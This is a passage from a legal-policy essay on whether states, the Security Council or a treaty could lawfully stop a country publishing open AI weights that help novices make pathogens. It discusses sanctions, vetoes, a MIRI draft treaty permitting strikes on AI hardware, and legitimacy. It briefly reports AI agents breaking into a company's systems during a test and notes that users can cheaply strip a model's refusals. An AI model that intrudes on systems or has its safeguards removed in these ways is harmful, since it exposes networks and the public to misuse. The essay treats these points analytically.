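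National control lists do not help A much either. Even the abandoned American rule of January 2025 exempted published weights. A could add R's model to its own list, but the Council can hardly have intended to let one state bind another by amending its own regulations.

So resolution 1540 probably does not forbid an ordinary release, and it gives A an arguable claim only when R knows about a particular group. The fifteen Council members could change this without a new resolution. They all sit on the committee that oversees 1540, which could issue guidance that dangerous weights count as related technology. The ICJ has said that later practice can help interpret a Council resolution. But the committee works by consensus, so any member could block the guidance.

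Even a clear breach would not let A use force. When the Council debated resolution 1540, Britain explained that the resolution did not authorise enforcement against states, and that enforcement would need a new Council decision.

### May fifteen states make law for everyone?

In 2004 several governments objected to the Council acting as a legislature. India, which was not a member that year, worried that the Council was taking over work that belongs to treaty negotiations and the General Assembly. Pakistan, which was a member, doubted that a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes should make disarmament rules for everyone else, but it voted for the resolution. The legal objection is that Chapter VII was meant for temporary emergencies, whereas a general duty on states to legislate has no end date and is imposed without the consent that treaties require.

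Defenders reply that Article 39 does not limit the Council to one country at a time, and that terrorists would benefit from the years it takes to negotiate and ratify a treaty. They can also point out that more than 180 states have reported to the 1540 committee on how they are complying, which states would be unlikely to do if they thought the resolution void.

This practice makes it hard to argue that the Council has no power to legislate. The political objection to legislating would still be stronger for AI than it was for weapons of mass destruction. By 2004 most states had renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty, and resolution 1540 mainly extended that commitment to private groups. No comparable agreement exists on open models. An order concerning only R would avoid this objection, because dealing with a specific danger is the Council's normal work. A ban on releasing any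 model above some level of capability would be legislation, and the Council would have to choose the level.

### A resolution on State R

The table sketches what the Council could find and order at each stage.

| Period | Finding under Article 39 | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 to 30 | The planned release would spread the means to make biological weapons | R withholds the weights while independent experts test the model, and gives them its trial results |
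| Day 30 to 90 | Public access to the weights threatens the peace | R removes its copy and hands over download records; all states require hosting companies to remove theirs |
| After Day 90 | The outbreak, and the risk of another, threaten the peace | The same, plus a freeze on R's reserves and a duty on all states to help find the group |

Article 40 suits the first stage well. It lets the Council call for temporary measures that do not prejudge anyone's rights, so R could accept a delay without admitting that it was wrong to plan the release. Backing a delay is also a much smaller step for hesitant Council members than backing sanctions.

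In the second stage, an order addressed to all states would also bind C, where a company hosts a copy of the weights. Article 41 allows the Council to order the interruption of means of communication, and Security Council Report notes that this phrase has been cited to support measures affecting digital networks. The Council would need to restrict publication explicitly, because the European Court of Human Rights held in 2011 that it would presume the Council did not intend states to violate human rights unless a resolution clearly required them to.

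The drafters would also have to decide how the sanctions end. If a resolution has no end date, any permanent member can keep its sanctions in force by vetoing their removal. Sanctions on Iraq lasted almost thirteen years, partly because the United States and Britain could block their removal. Since R cannot recall the weights, states friendly to R would want the sanctions to end on conditions it can meet, such as sharing its data and submitting its next model for testing.

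To authorise force under Article 42, the Council would have to consider measures short of force inadequate and approve the operation in clear words. It is very unlikely to do so. In 2011 Russia and China abstained when the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and they later accused NATO of using the resolution to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Both have been wary of similar wording since.

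### The veto and open models

Under Article 27(3), a non-procedural decision needs nine of fifteen votes, with no permanent member voting against it. Abstaining does not count as a veto. A member that is a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommendations for settling the dispute peacefully under Chapter VI, but may vote on action under Chapter VII. So if R were a permanent member, it could veto sanctions against itself. Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine the day after the invasion began.

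R might well be a permanent member, or a state where a permanent member has large interests. Many of the leading open developers are in China, and the US government's AI action plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. France's best-known AI company, Mistral, publishes many of its models. Each of these governments would consider whether a resolution on R could later apply to its own companies.

If R had no powerful friends, the five permanent members might still agree to act. They agreed to sanction North Korea five days after its first nuclear test in October 2006, and China and Russia were still voting for much heavier sanctions in 2017. That cooperation has since weakened. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea, and in March 2024 Russia ended the work of the UN experts who monitored the existing ones. A month later Russia vetoed a resolution reaffirming the ban on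 placing nuclear weapons in orbit, although a treaty already binds it to that ban. Since the Council could not reaffirm an existing rule on nuclear weapons, it seems unlikely to agree on a new one about AI weights.

### What the members say about AI

Britain called the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that a system that improves our understanding of biology can also help build biological weapons, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. The United States called the second formal meeting in December 2024. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) also lists informal sessions on disinformation in December 2023 and on trustworthy AI in April 2025.

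Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, asked the Council in 2024 to ensure that regulation did not hinder open-source models. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts* quotes him as saying there was no evidence that AI significantly increased threats beyond those from search engines and textbooks. R's trial would answer that claim for one model, but not for open models generally.

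The main obstacle is American and Chinese policy. At a September 2025 debate organised by South Korea, the American delegate rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI and called a fixation on existential risks a danger to progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. China urged governments to reach a consensus on global governance.

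France called the most prominent meeting, on 23 September 2026, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, spoke. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed agreements narrow enough for every state to support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models.

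Clément Delangue of Hugging Face defended open models with an example from his own company. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, Hugging Face relied on a Chinese model to help defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. R's supporters would cite this, but a model does not need to be able to teach novices virology to help defend a network.

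Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that governments cannot govern technology they do not understand. He also said that dialogue at the UN must not drift towards global governance, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused major powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and called on countries to promote open-source ecosystems. He also wanted companies to accept legal regulation and, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), called for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation.

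These statements don't rule out a resolution on R. The United States objects to a global regulator, but it could consistently support sanctions on one hostile state over one dangerous model. China generally favours open models, but it voted for resolution 1540 and does not want terrorists to have pathogens. Still, an order stopping a government from publishing a model would be the most intrusive act of global AI governance so far, so the United States would have to explain the exception. China would have to support an American-backed ban on an open model after publicly complaining that the United States wants to monopolise AI.

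Other members want the Council to do more, within limits. Latvian President Edgars Rinkēvičs, whose country then held the Council presidency, said on 24 November 2026 that AI models should be tested before they become publicly available, according to Mixnews' *Быть на шаг впереди рисков* (2026). He also asked for independent evaluation, which is close to what A would want from R before Day 30. Secretary-General António Guterres called for shared ways to evaluate and verify risks, Yeni Şafak reports. India, which is not a Council member, called potential misuse by terrorists "a matter of grave concern", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026).

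But Latvia's ambassador had said earlier that month that the Council did not intend to set global rules for AI and would leave that to the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. Latvia and Greece have instead set up an informal expert group on technology and security. Sada El-Balad's *مجلس الأمن يبحث اليوم مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي والتقنيات الناشئة على أمن الملاحة* reports that eight other members joined them, and that Russia has reservations about bringing AI broadly within the Council's remit. Ten members are one more than a resolution needs, but supporting an expert group doesn't commit them to sanctions, and a single veto would block a resolution even if all ten voted for it.

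These meetings have produced statements but no binding rules on AI. A would have a better chance of getting R onto the agenda by presenting it as a terrorism problem. The Council already treats the Islamic State group as a threat to the peace. The United Nations' *Terrorists’ Use of Emerging Technologies Poses Evolving Threat to International Peace, Stability* (2026) describes a briefing that year at which speakers counted the group's use of advanced AI as part of that threat.

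### Thirty days

The Council can act quickly after a shock. It imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. It is much slower without a shock. Resolution 1540 took about seven months from President George W. Bush's proposal to the vote. The Council can stall even during a pandemic. It adopted its first COVID-19 resolution on 1 July 2020, almost four months after the World Health Organization (WHO) called the outbreak a pandemic, largely because China and the United States disagreed over whether to mention the WHO.

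A would have 30 days to act and only a forecast to rely on. Any Council member could ask for a meeting on Day 1, and A could present R's trial results if it had them. R would dispute A's interpretation and suggest an independent assessment. That would sound reasonable to members without AI expertise, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation notes that the Council has no structured access to such expertise. If R kept to its planned date, the assessment would arrive after the release. A should therefore first ask for the release to be delayed until the assessment R suggested is ready.

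Security Council Report similarly says that the risks of new technology in general may become visible only once they are harder to contain, and recommends that the Council anticipate them. But the Council's members first have to agree on the danger, and they have rarely done so before something went wrong.

### The disputed return of sanctions on Iran

A resolution might not end the legal argument even if it passed. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with six powers and the EU, and the Council lifted its sanctions in resolution 2231. The negotiators wanted the sanctions to return if Iran cheated, without giving Russia or China a veto. Once a participant in the deal complained of a serious violation, the old sanctions would therefore return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted them back could veto that vote.

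Britain, France and Germany complained to the Council about Iran on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted failed on 19 September, with four votes in favour (China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria) and nine against. The sanctions returned on 27 September, at least in the view of the three European governments and the United States.

Russia, China and Iran called the step void. They argued that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and had broken the deal themselves by keeping some of their own sanctions past the date for lifting them. The Europeans replied that they had begun the dispute procedure in 2020 and Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limits. The EU restored its measures within days, while Russia and China refused to recognise any duty to do the same.

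The European reading seems better, because resolution 2231 required the notice to the Council to come from a participant, and all three European states were still participants. Even so, not every state applies the sanctions. Banks in Paris and Shanghai now face opposite official accounts of the same UN resolution, and the Council has no procedure for settling the dispute.

The same could happen to R. Suppose the Council ordered R to "take all feasible steps" to limit the spread of the weights, and R took down its download page and did nothing more. A would say R had defied the order, R's friends would say it had complied, and B would have to decide which view to accept. Precise orders with dates and a named body to check compliance would make such a dispute less likely, though the Council often has to accept vague wording to avoid a veto. The Iran episode also shows that permanent members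 can agree in advance to a procedure for future sanctions that none of them can veto. They did so only after a decade of negotiation, and the result has probably made Russia and China less willing to do it again.

### Going to the General Assembly

If a veto blocked the Council, A could go to the General Assembly, where all 193 members vote and nobody has a veto. The Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution in 1950 to get around Soviet vetoes during the Korean War. It allows the Assembly to take up a threat to the peace when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. Any nine Council members, or a majority of UN members, can call an emergency session, and no permanent member can veto the call because it counts as a procedural matter. Since 2022, any veto also automatically triggers an Assembly debate on it within ten working days.

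This route can be fast. Two days after Russia vetoed a resolution on Ukraine in February 2022, the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly despite Russia's objection. On 2 March, the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand Russia's withdrawal. If a member vetoed a resolution on R by Day 20, the Assembly could in principle vote before Day 30.

But the Assembly can only recommend measures. In 1962 the ICJ held that coercive action is for the Council. Under the 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, the Assembly may recommend force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Before the outbreak, A could claim at most a threat to the peace, which would not be enough. Lawyers disagree about whether an Assembly recommendation can excuse a breach of another obligation, but most think it cannot do so by itself. A recommendation would still strengthen A's other arguments by showing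 that most states regarded the release as dangerous, and it might help to show that R owed its duty of care to everyone.

A could not count on winning the vote, either. Support for Ukraine fell as the Assembly's requests became more demanding, and a November 2022 resolution on reparations passed by 94 votes to 14, with 73 abstentions. A would also be asking poorer countries to condemn a free model. In the Council's 2025 debate, Somalia's president warned of digital colonialism in Africa, and Sierra Leone's foreign minister objected to a few countries and companies holding so much power. Many governments see an open model as a way to avoid depending on them. A would have to persuade these governments that a pathogen would hurt their countries most, which may well be true of those with weak health systems.

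The Assembly can also ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on whether international law already forbids such releases. The opinion would not be binding, but courts and governments would give it great weight, and no permanent member could veto the request. The climate opinion took more than two years, from the Assembly's request in March 2023 to the court's answer in July 2025, so an opinion would come too late to help A with the release on Day 30.

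## Could a treaty supply the legal ground?

States A and B could try to create the missing rule by treaty. If R had joined a treaty that forbade the release, A would no longer have to argue that an old duty about smelter fumes also applies to software. If the treaty also required its parties to stop private publishers, A would not have to prove that R controlled the firm in variant 3. Every party would have a legal interest in R's compliance, so B could demand that R stop.

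A treaty can also change what states may do about a breach. Under Article 55 of the Articles on State Responsibility, special rules that states agree among themselves replace the general ones. For example, when a WTO member loses a trade case and does not comply, the organisation can authorise the winner to raise tariffs above the ceilings the winner had promised. A treaty on weights could similarly allow every party to freeze R's reserves, including those that had suffered no injury.

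A treaty might help A most by letting it act earlier. Under existing law, A has almost nothing to respond to before Day 30. If the treaty required governments to submit a powerful model for independent testing as soon as its training ended, R would already be in breach on Day 0, and A could take countermeasures while they might still prevent the release.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a violator

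Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, parties must accept inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. UNIDIR's *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes how the convention combines fact-finding with set decision procedures and sanctions. The sanctions are in Article XII, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, which provides for three responses:

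1. If the OPCW's Executive Council asks a state to correct a problem and the state misses the deadline, the Conference, in which all parties vote, may suspend that state's rights under the convention.
2. If banned activities could seriously damage the convention's purpose, the Conference may recommend collective measures "in conformity with international law".
3. In particularly grave cases, the Conference must take the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

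The words "in conformity with international law" mean that the Conference can coordinate sanctions but cannot excuse unlawful ones. If freezing a central bank's reserves breaches state immunity, a recommendation under Article XII does not make the freeze lawful.

Syria is the only state that has lost rights under the article. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave it 90 days to take three steps, which included declaring its remaining chemical weapons. Syria took none of them. In April 2021 the Conference suspended its right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. Syria remained a member. In November 2023 the Conference went further and called on parties to keep certain chemicals, equipment and technology from reaching Syria. The vote was 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions, according to The Independent's *Members of global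 chemical weapons watchdog vote to keep Syria from getting poison gas materials*.

Syria began to cooperate only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Taha, 2026) reports that the OPCW restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026. So the sanctions probably did little to change Assad's behaviour. They were also slow. The suspension came nine months after the Council's request, and the trade measures more than three years after it. A would have 30 days.

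The convention does not authorise force either. When the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites in April 2018, Britain defended the strikes as humanitarian intervention, not as enforcement of the convention.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, has proposed much stronger enforcement. Its premise, stated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. In November 2025, four members of its Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which contains the full text of a treaty and a commentary on each article. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have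 the political will to adopt the treaty.

The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The treaty would cap the computation anyone may use to train a model, place large clusters of AI chips under inspection, and ban research that makes powerful AI cheaper to build.

None of this clearly forbids R's release, because the authors' target is the creation of new systems, not the spread of finished ones.

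| Article | What it restricts | Does it cover publishing finished weights? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Developing or deploying superintelligence, and activities described elsewhere in the treaty that bring it closer | Only if the model is superintelligent or the release breaks another article |
| IV | Training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and retraining older models above 10²³ | No, only the training |
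| V | Keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips together outside declared facilities | No |
| VIII | Prohibited research, including publishing it or providing "controlled tools" | Probably not, since the ban concerns methods for building AI |

A could first argue from this text that R's model counts as a "controlled tool" under Article VIII because other people could use it for prohibited research. The draft does not define the term, so the argument might work for a model that can do AI research by itself, but it is a stretch for one that is dangerous because of the virology knowledge it contains. The treaty even encourages specialised research in fields such as drug discovery.

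The second argument is that R broke the training cap. A breach is quite plausible, because training DeepSeek-V3, an open model from 2024, took about three times the permitted computation. Under Article II, unauthorised training above the cap counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. But the treaty's enforcement measures are meant to stop dangerous activities and must end when those activities do. Since the training is over by Day 0, A could punish R for it but would gain no power to stop the publication.

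The authors concede that preventing people from using weights that are already public is not feasible, so they would ban only heavy retraining. A user can remove a model's refusals with far less computation than heavy retraining takes. They also say that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would need more invasive controls than the draft contains. R's model is in that position, at least for pathogens. Separately, they recommend that the United States and China develop standards now for open weights and biological weapons.

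A treaty that covered R's release would therefore need an additional article with capability thresholds like those Hendrycks and colleagues propose. The article would have to specify a test and who runs it, require governments to stop private firms as well as their own laboratories, and forbid announcing a release date before the test results are in.

### From a complaint to an air strike

If governments added such an article and kept the rest of the draft, A would notify R of its concern under Article XI. R would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. A could then ask the Executive Council for help, including a surprise inspection, for which R would have to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make R give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

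Article XII defines these actions broadly to include hacking to sabotage AI development, seizing chips and using military force to destroy AI hardware. Any party may take them without the Council's permission if it has credible evidence of a violation and the action is necessary and proportionate. It should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, but it can skip these steps in an emergency.

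A would also have to publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, though it could delay the statement for security reasons. The article forbids annexation and regime change, and A must stop once the threat has ended. But A only has to limit civilian harm where practical and "subject to mission requirements". A would still have to follow the law of armed conflict, which contains no such qualification.

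The other parties, including R, promise not to treat a justified Protective Action as aggression or respond to it with reprisals or sanctions. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a party that misused the power.

That review would be weak if the United States or China carried out the strike, because the Council decides by consensus and either country could apparently block a finding against itself. The draft would also leave sanctions to the two governments most able to launch such attacks, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves them to a conference in which every party votes.

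### States that never joined, and states that left

Article XII also applies to states outside the treaty, but under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent. If R never signed, A's agreement with B cannot give A a right to bomb R, and R keeps its right of self-defence. B's promise not to punish A would bind B, but it would not make the strike lawful.

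Keeping its promise to A could put B in breach of international law. Article I of the draft requires parties to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against AI projects in non-party states. But under the Articles on State Responsibility, states must not recognise as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, or help maintain that situation. If A's strike were an act of aggression, B's duties under general law would prevail over its promise.

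A treaty can still put lawful pressure on outsiders. Since 2000 the Chemical Weapons Convention has forbidden its parties to trade a category of chemicals with non-parties. The MIRI draft has a similar rule for AI chips, with a presumption against exports to non-parties. An outsider that belongs to the WTO could bring a complaint there, but refusing to supply chips is much easier to defend than destroying them. A treaty rule can also become customary law that binds outsiders, though that usually takes years.

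Leaving the draft treaty is harder than leaving most arms treaties. A state must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and use that time to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. If the notice period were 90 days, R could announce its withdrawal on Day 0 and publish lawfully on Day 90. The longer period would give A a full year to negotiate or prepare.

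Under Article XV, a state also remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves the treaty. Some treaty duties can outlast membership. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing foreign investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. But a lasting duty to protect investors is very different from lasting exposure to air strikes. Scher and colleagues cite the Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea, which had already announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council imposed those sanctions under Chapter VII, so they do not show that a treaty can authorise force against a former member.

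### Can a state agree in advance to be attacked?

If R were still a party, A could argue that R had consented to Protective Actions when it joined. But R's government would have given that consent years earlier and would object strongly on the day of the attack.

The best precedent for such consent is Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty, adopted in 2000. It gives the Union the right to intervene in a member state, by decision of the assembly of heads of state, in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Union has never used this right. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of up to 5,000 for Burundi and said it would recommend using Article 4(h) if the government refused to accept the force. Burundi refused, and the assembly sent a delegation instead. Many lawyers think the Union would need the UN Security Council's approval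 anyway, because Article 53 of the UN Charter requires it for enforcement by regional organisations.

The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus is closer to the MIRI draft because it lets a single state act. Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the island's independence and constitution, and if they could not agree on joint action, each reserved the right to act with the "sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created. In July 1974 officers backed by Greece's military government overthrew the president of Cyprus. Britain declined to act jointly, and Turkey invaded, citing the treaty. Cyprus replied that "action" did not include force and that the Charter would prevail if it did. By August the constitutional government had returned, but Turkey launched a second offensive and took more than a third of the island, where its troops remain.

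Lawyers still disagree about whether the treaty permitted the first landing. The draft avoids one source of that dispute by naming military action explicitly, but the others remain. Under Article 103 of the Charter, the ban on force prevails over any conflicting treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, and the parties cannot save it by removing the conflicting clause. A court would probably avoid that result by reading Article XII as permitting only the force that the Charter already allows, in which case the article would add nothing to A's rights.

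One response is that force used with a state's consent is not force against that state, so it does not conflict with the Charter. This is sound for troops that a government has invited and still wants. But in Congo v. Uganda (2005), the ICJ held that the Congo could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops at any time and without formalities. That consent was looser than a treaty commitment, so the judgment does not settle whether a state can withdraw consent given by treaty. Still, if a government may expel soldiers it invited, it is hard to see why it would have to accept missiles it no longer consents to.

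### Self-defence, and the case for explicit terms

Scher and colleagues also rely on self-defence. Article XII of their draft cites Article 51 of the Charter and says that the speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. This is the draft's weakest legal claim, since a training run is not an armed attack. Abecassis, a co-author, calls the coalition a defensive military one. But even NATO's founding treaty commits members to help each other only after an armed attack, and an alliance cannot broaden its members' right of self-defence.

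The draft's precedents have a similar problem. They include UN sanctions on Iran, which had the Security Council's authority, and Stuxnet, for which no government has offered a legal defence. The draft also cites the disputed strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, which Russia and China condemned. It says that it cites precedents to show that a measure is feasible. The list is convincing evidence that governments will use force against a weapons programme they fear, but poor evidence that the law allows them to.

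Their best argument is that spelling out the conditions for force lets a treaty's drafters limit what states do and makes the threat clearer. Other agreements usually leave the threat unspoken, and the team thinks states will act against a rogue project whatever a treaty says. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the same team, had argued that deterrence fails without a red line that others can monitor, and a cap on computation is much easier to monitor than a vague fear of dominance.

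Public reasons and stated limits are useful because other governments can check them. But Turkey was also bound by a stated aim in 1974, and it did not stop when that aim was met. The draft improves on the Cyprus treaty, which had no reviewing body, but only modestly, because the attacker may be able to block the review.

### Agreeing to less than force

Parties can consent in advance to measures short of force with much less legal risk. Proposed measures include switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. The two countries could also keep important hardware in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner left the treaty. Each would have accepted the mechanism when it installed the equipment, so using it on the agreed terms would not be a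 hostile intrusion.

Weights are harder to control this way, because a copy runs on any suitable machine. Parties could agree to hold each finished model in a jointly guarded facility until independent testers cleared it, and to order hosting companies to remove any model published without clearance. If C joined, A would no longer need to threaten C's companies with secondary sanctions. Copies hosted in countries outside the treaty would stay online unless those countries chose to remove them.

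## Does a weak legal ground make enforcement illegitimate?

A's countermeasures would rest on a disputed reading of older law, and any force it used would probably have no legal ground. Other governments and their voters might still think A was right. Scholars discuss this as a question of legitimacy, though Buchanan and Keohane, in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, remark that the word's meaning is often unclear.

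A measure is legal if it complies with the law. Calling it legitimate can mean either that there are good moral reasons to support it or that people believe it is justified, which pollsters can measure. People may support a measure that is neither legal nor morally justified. For example, if A wrecked R's laboratory on Day 20, A's voters might cheer even though the attack was illegal and, because R had a backup, useless. Legality still matters to both kinds of legitimacy, because breaking a rule that protects everyone is a moral reason against a measure, and some people will think less of a measure once they learn it is illegal.

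### Illegal but legitimate

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop Yugoslav forces from killing and expelling Kosovo's Albanian majority. The Security Council had not authorised the campaign, but when Russia proposed a resolution demanding an end to it, only three of the fifteen members voted in favour.

The Independent International Commission on Kosovo, which Sweden's prime minister had proposed, reported in 2000 that the campaign was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council had not approved it. It was legitimate because diplomacy had failed and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from a long period of oppression. For future cases the commission proposed three minimum conditions:

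1. Civilians are suffering severe and sustained violations of their rights, or great hardship because their state has collapsed.
2. The overriding aim is to protect the victims directly.
3. The method has a reasonable chance of ending the catastrophe quickly, spares civilians as far as possible and does not punish the target government.

The commission also expected the attackers to have tried diplomacy, sanctions and the Security Council, and to have broad support from other states. It thought the gap between law and legitimacy was dangerous, and wanted the General Assembly to adopt principles that would close it.

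Critics say this exception would leave the ban on force with little effect, because nearly every attacker believes its cause is just, or says so. In February 2022 Vladimir Putin claimed to be protecting people in eastern Ukraine from genocide, and reminded his audience that NATO had bombed Belgrade without the Security Council's approval. Shany and Cohen, writing in Just Security, explain that international law is supposed to offer a common language because leaders disagree about morality. Chesterman (2002), in *Legality Versus Legitimacy*, thought the Kosovo debate suggested a view of law as just one policy justification among others.

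One answer is to treat such a war as a wrong with mitigating circumstances. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder for killing and eating a dying cabin boy, and the Crown reduced their death sentences to six months in prison. The American lawyer Thomas Franck used this case to show that a legal system can keep a ban and still be lenient to those who break it. Vidmar similarly separates justifications, which make force lawful, from excuses, which leave it unlawful but reduce the state's responsibility. Excused force then does not count as practice that could create a new customary right. Vidmar links these excuses to necessity, but under the Articles on State Responsibility a successful plea of necessity removes the wrongfulness.

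Maastricht University's *Excusing illegal use of force* concedes that states may accept each other's excuses too easily under this scheme. International law has no jury, so the governments judging A's excuse would include its allies. A could still admit that it broke the law, explain why and offer R compensation, though governments rarely do this. That would damage the ban on force less than inventing a right to bomb laboratories would.

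### Would A meet the Kosovo conditions?

The commission wrote its conditions with governments that abuse their own people in mind, so A would have to adapt them. Even if grave harm to civilians is enough, whoever causes it, an attack on R's laboratory would not meet all three conditions at any point. On Day 20, an operation to delete the weights would aim to protect people and might work, but nobody is suffering yet. After Day 90 people are dying, but attacking the laboratory would not end the outbreak. On the same reading, a raid on the criminals' hidden laboratory might meet all three conditions, and A's claim of self-defence is also strongest there.

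Sanctions need less justification than force, since the commission wanted governments to try them first. But a freeze meant as punishment would be hard to defend morally as well as legally, because it would harm ordinary people in R for a decision they did not make.

### Making governments answer for preventive force

Before Day 30, A has a different problem from NATO's in 1999, because the harm it fears has not begun. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, consider force against harm that is neither occurring nor imminent. They argue that it can be justified only within institutions that hold governments to account for their claims. Their proposal works as follows:

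1. A state that wants to act first signs a contract with a diverse group of states.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees that an impartial body will review the operation afterwards.
3. The reviewers check whether both the supporters and the opponents of action told the truth, and whether the force was proportionate.
4. Depending on the findings, either the states that attacked or the states that opposed the attack face sanctions.
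5. If the Council blocks the operation, the state may take its case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own checks before and after.

Powerful states might refuse to pay afterwards, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest placing money in escrow beforehand, as in the 1981 settlement of the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran. They also suggest that the Council agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that an attacker could not veto the verdict.

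R's case would suit this kind of review quite well. If A stopped the release, independent testers could still repeat R's trial and check whether the model helped novices as much as A claimed. They could not determine whether anyone would have used it to cause an outbreak. The proposal would also be hard to carry out in 30 days, and governments that favour open models might see a coalition of democracies as a group of their competitors.

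The moral objection is harder to answer. Buchanan and Keohane cite the criminal law of conspiracy, under which people can be guilty before they carry out a planned crime. But conspirators intend the crime, whereas R is at most reckless. People in R's laboratory would die for publishing something that a stranger might misuse. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply in the same journal, disputes the argument that preventive force can sometimes be justified. A's sabotage would be much easier to justify morally if it deleted files and hurt nobody.

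### Clear rules, evenly applied

In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), Franck argued that governments often obey international rules that nobody enforces because they see those rules as legitimate. He identified four properties that strengthen this pull towards compliance. The rule is clear about what it forbids. It carries recognised signs of authority, such as a formal signing. It treats like cases alike, or has a principled reason for treating them differently. It fits within a larger system of rules about how states make and interpret law.

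A rule against dangerous releases would fail on clarity without an agreed test of danger. Franck distinguished "idiot rules", which anyone can apply but which give silly results in unusual cases, from "sophist" rules, which handle those cases better but need a trusted judge. The cap on training computation in MIRI's draft treaty is closer to an idiot rule, since it would catch a large harmless model and miss a small one that specialised in viruses. A ban on models that substantially help novices make pathogens would be more accurate, but somebody would have to decide what counts as substantial help, and R has no reason to trust A to do it.

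A harder test for A is whether it treats like cases alike. Lawyers replying to Shany and Cohen in Just Security doubt that even the governments that attacked Iran, or tacitly supported the attack, would accept a right of self-preservation that others could use against them. They add that neither the United States nor Israel set out a doctrine that every state could invoke. A similarly faces the question of whether it would accept enforcement against itself if its own firms released similar weights.

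Suppose A is the United States. If Chinese tests showed that an American open model helped novices make a pathogen, Washington would almost certainly not accept a freeze on its reserves or Chinese hacking of an American laboratory. France would have the same difficulty if the model were Mistral's. A country with no AI developers could accept the rule easily, because it would give up nothing by doing so.

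R would also ask about closed models, since A's companies may sell access to a model that is better at biology than the one R released. A can reply that those companies can refuse requests and ban customers, whereas R can't. This difference is relevant if the safeguards work.

A could prepare for these questions by forbidding its own firms to release models above the same threshold and letting the same foreign testers examine them. It could also state in advance which sanctions it would accept if it broke the rule.

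Failing the test would not make R's release safe. A burglar is not entitled to go free just because the police missed another one. Stopping some dangerous releases also protects more people than stopping none. But if A had ignored a similar release by an ally, other governments could reasonably suspect that A mainly wanted to hold back a competitor. A's critics may be selective too. Shany and Cohen point out that some states that condemned the 2026 strikes on Iran had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine when it began.

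### The sceptics

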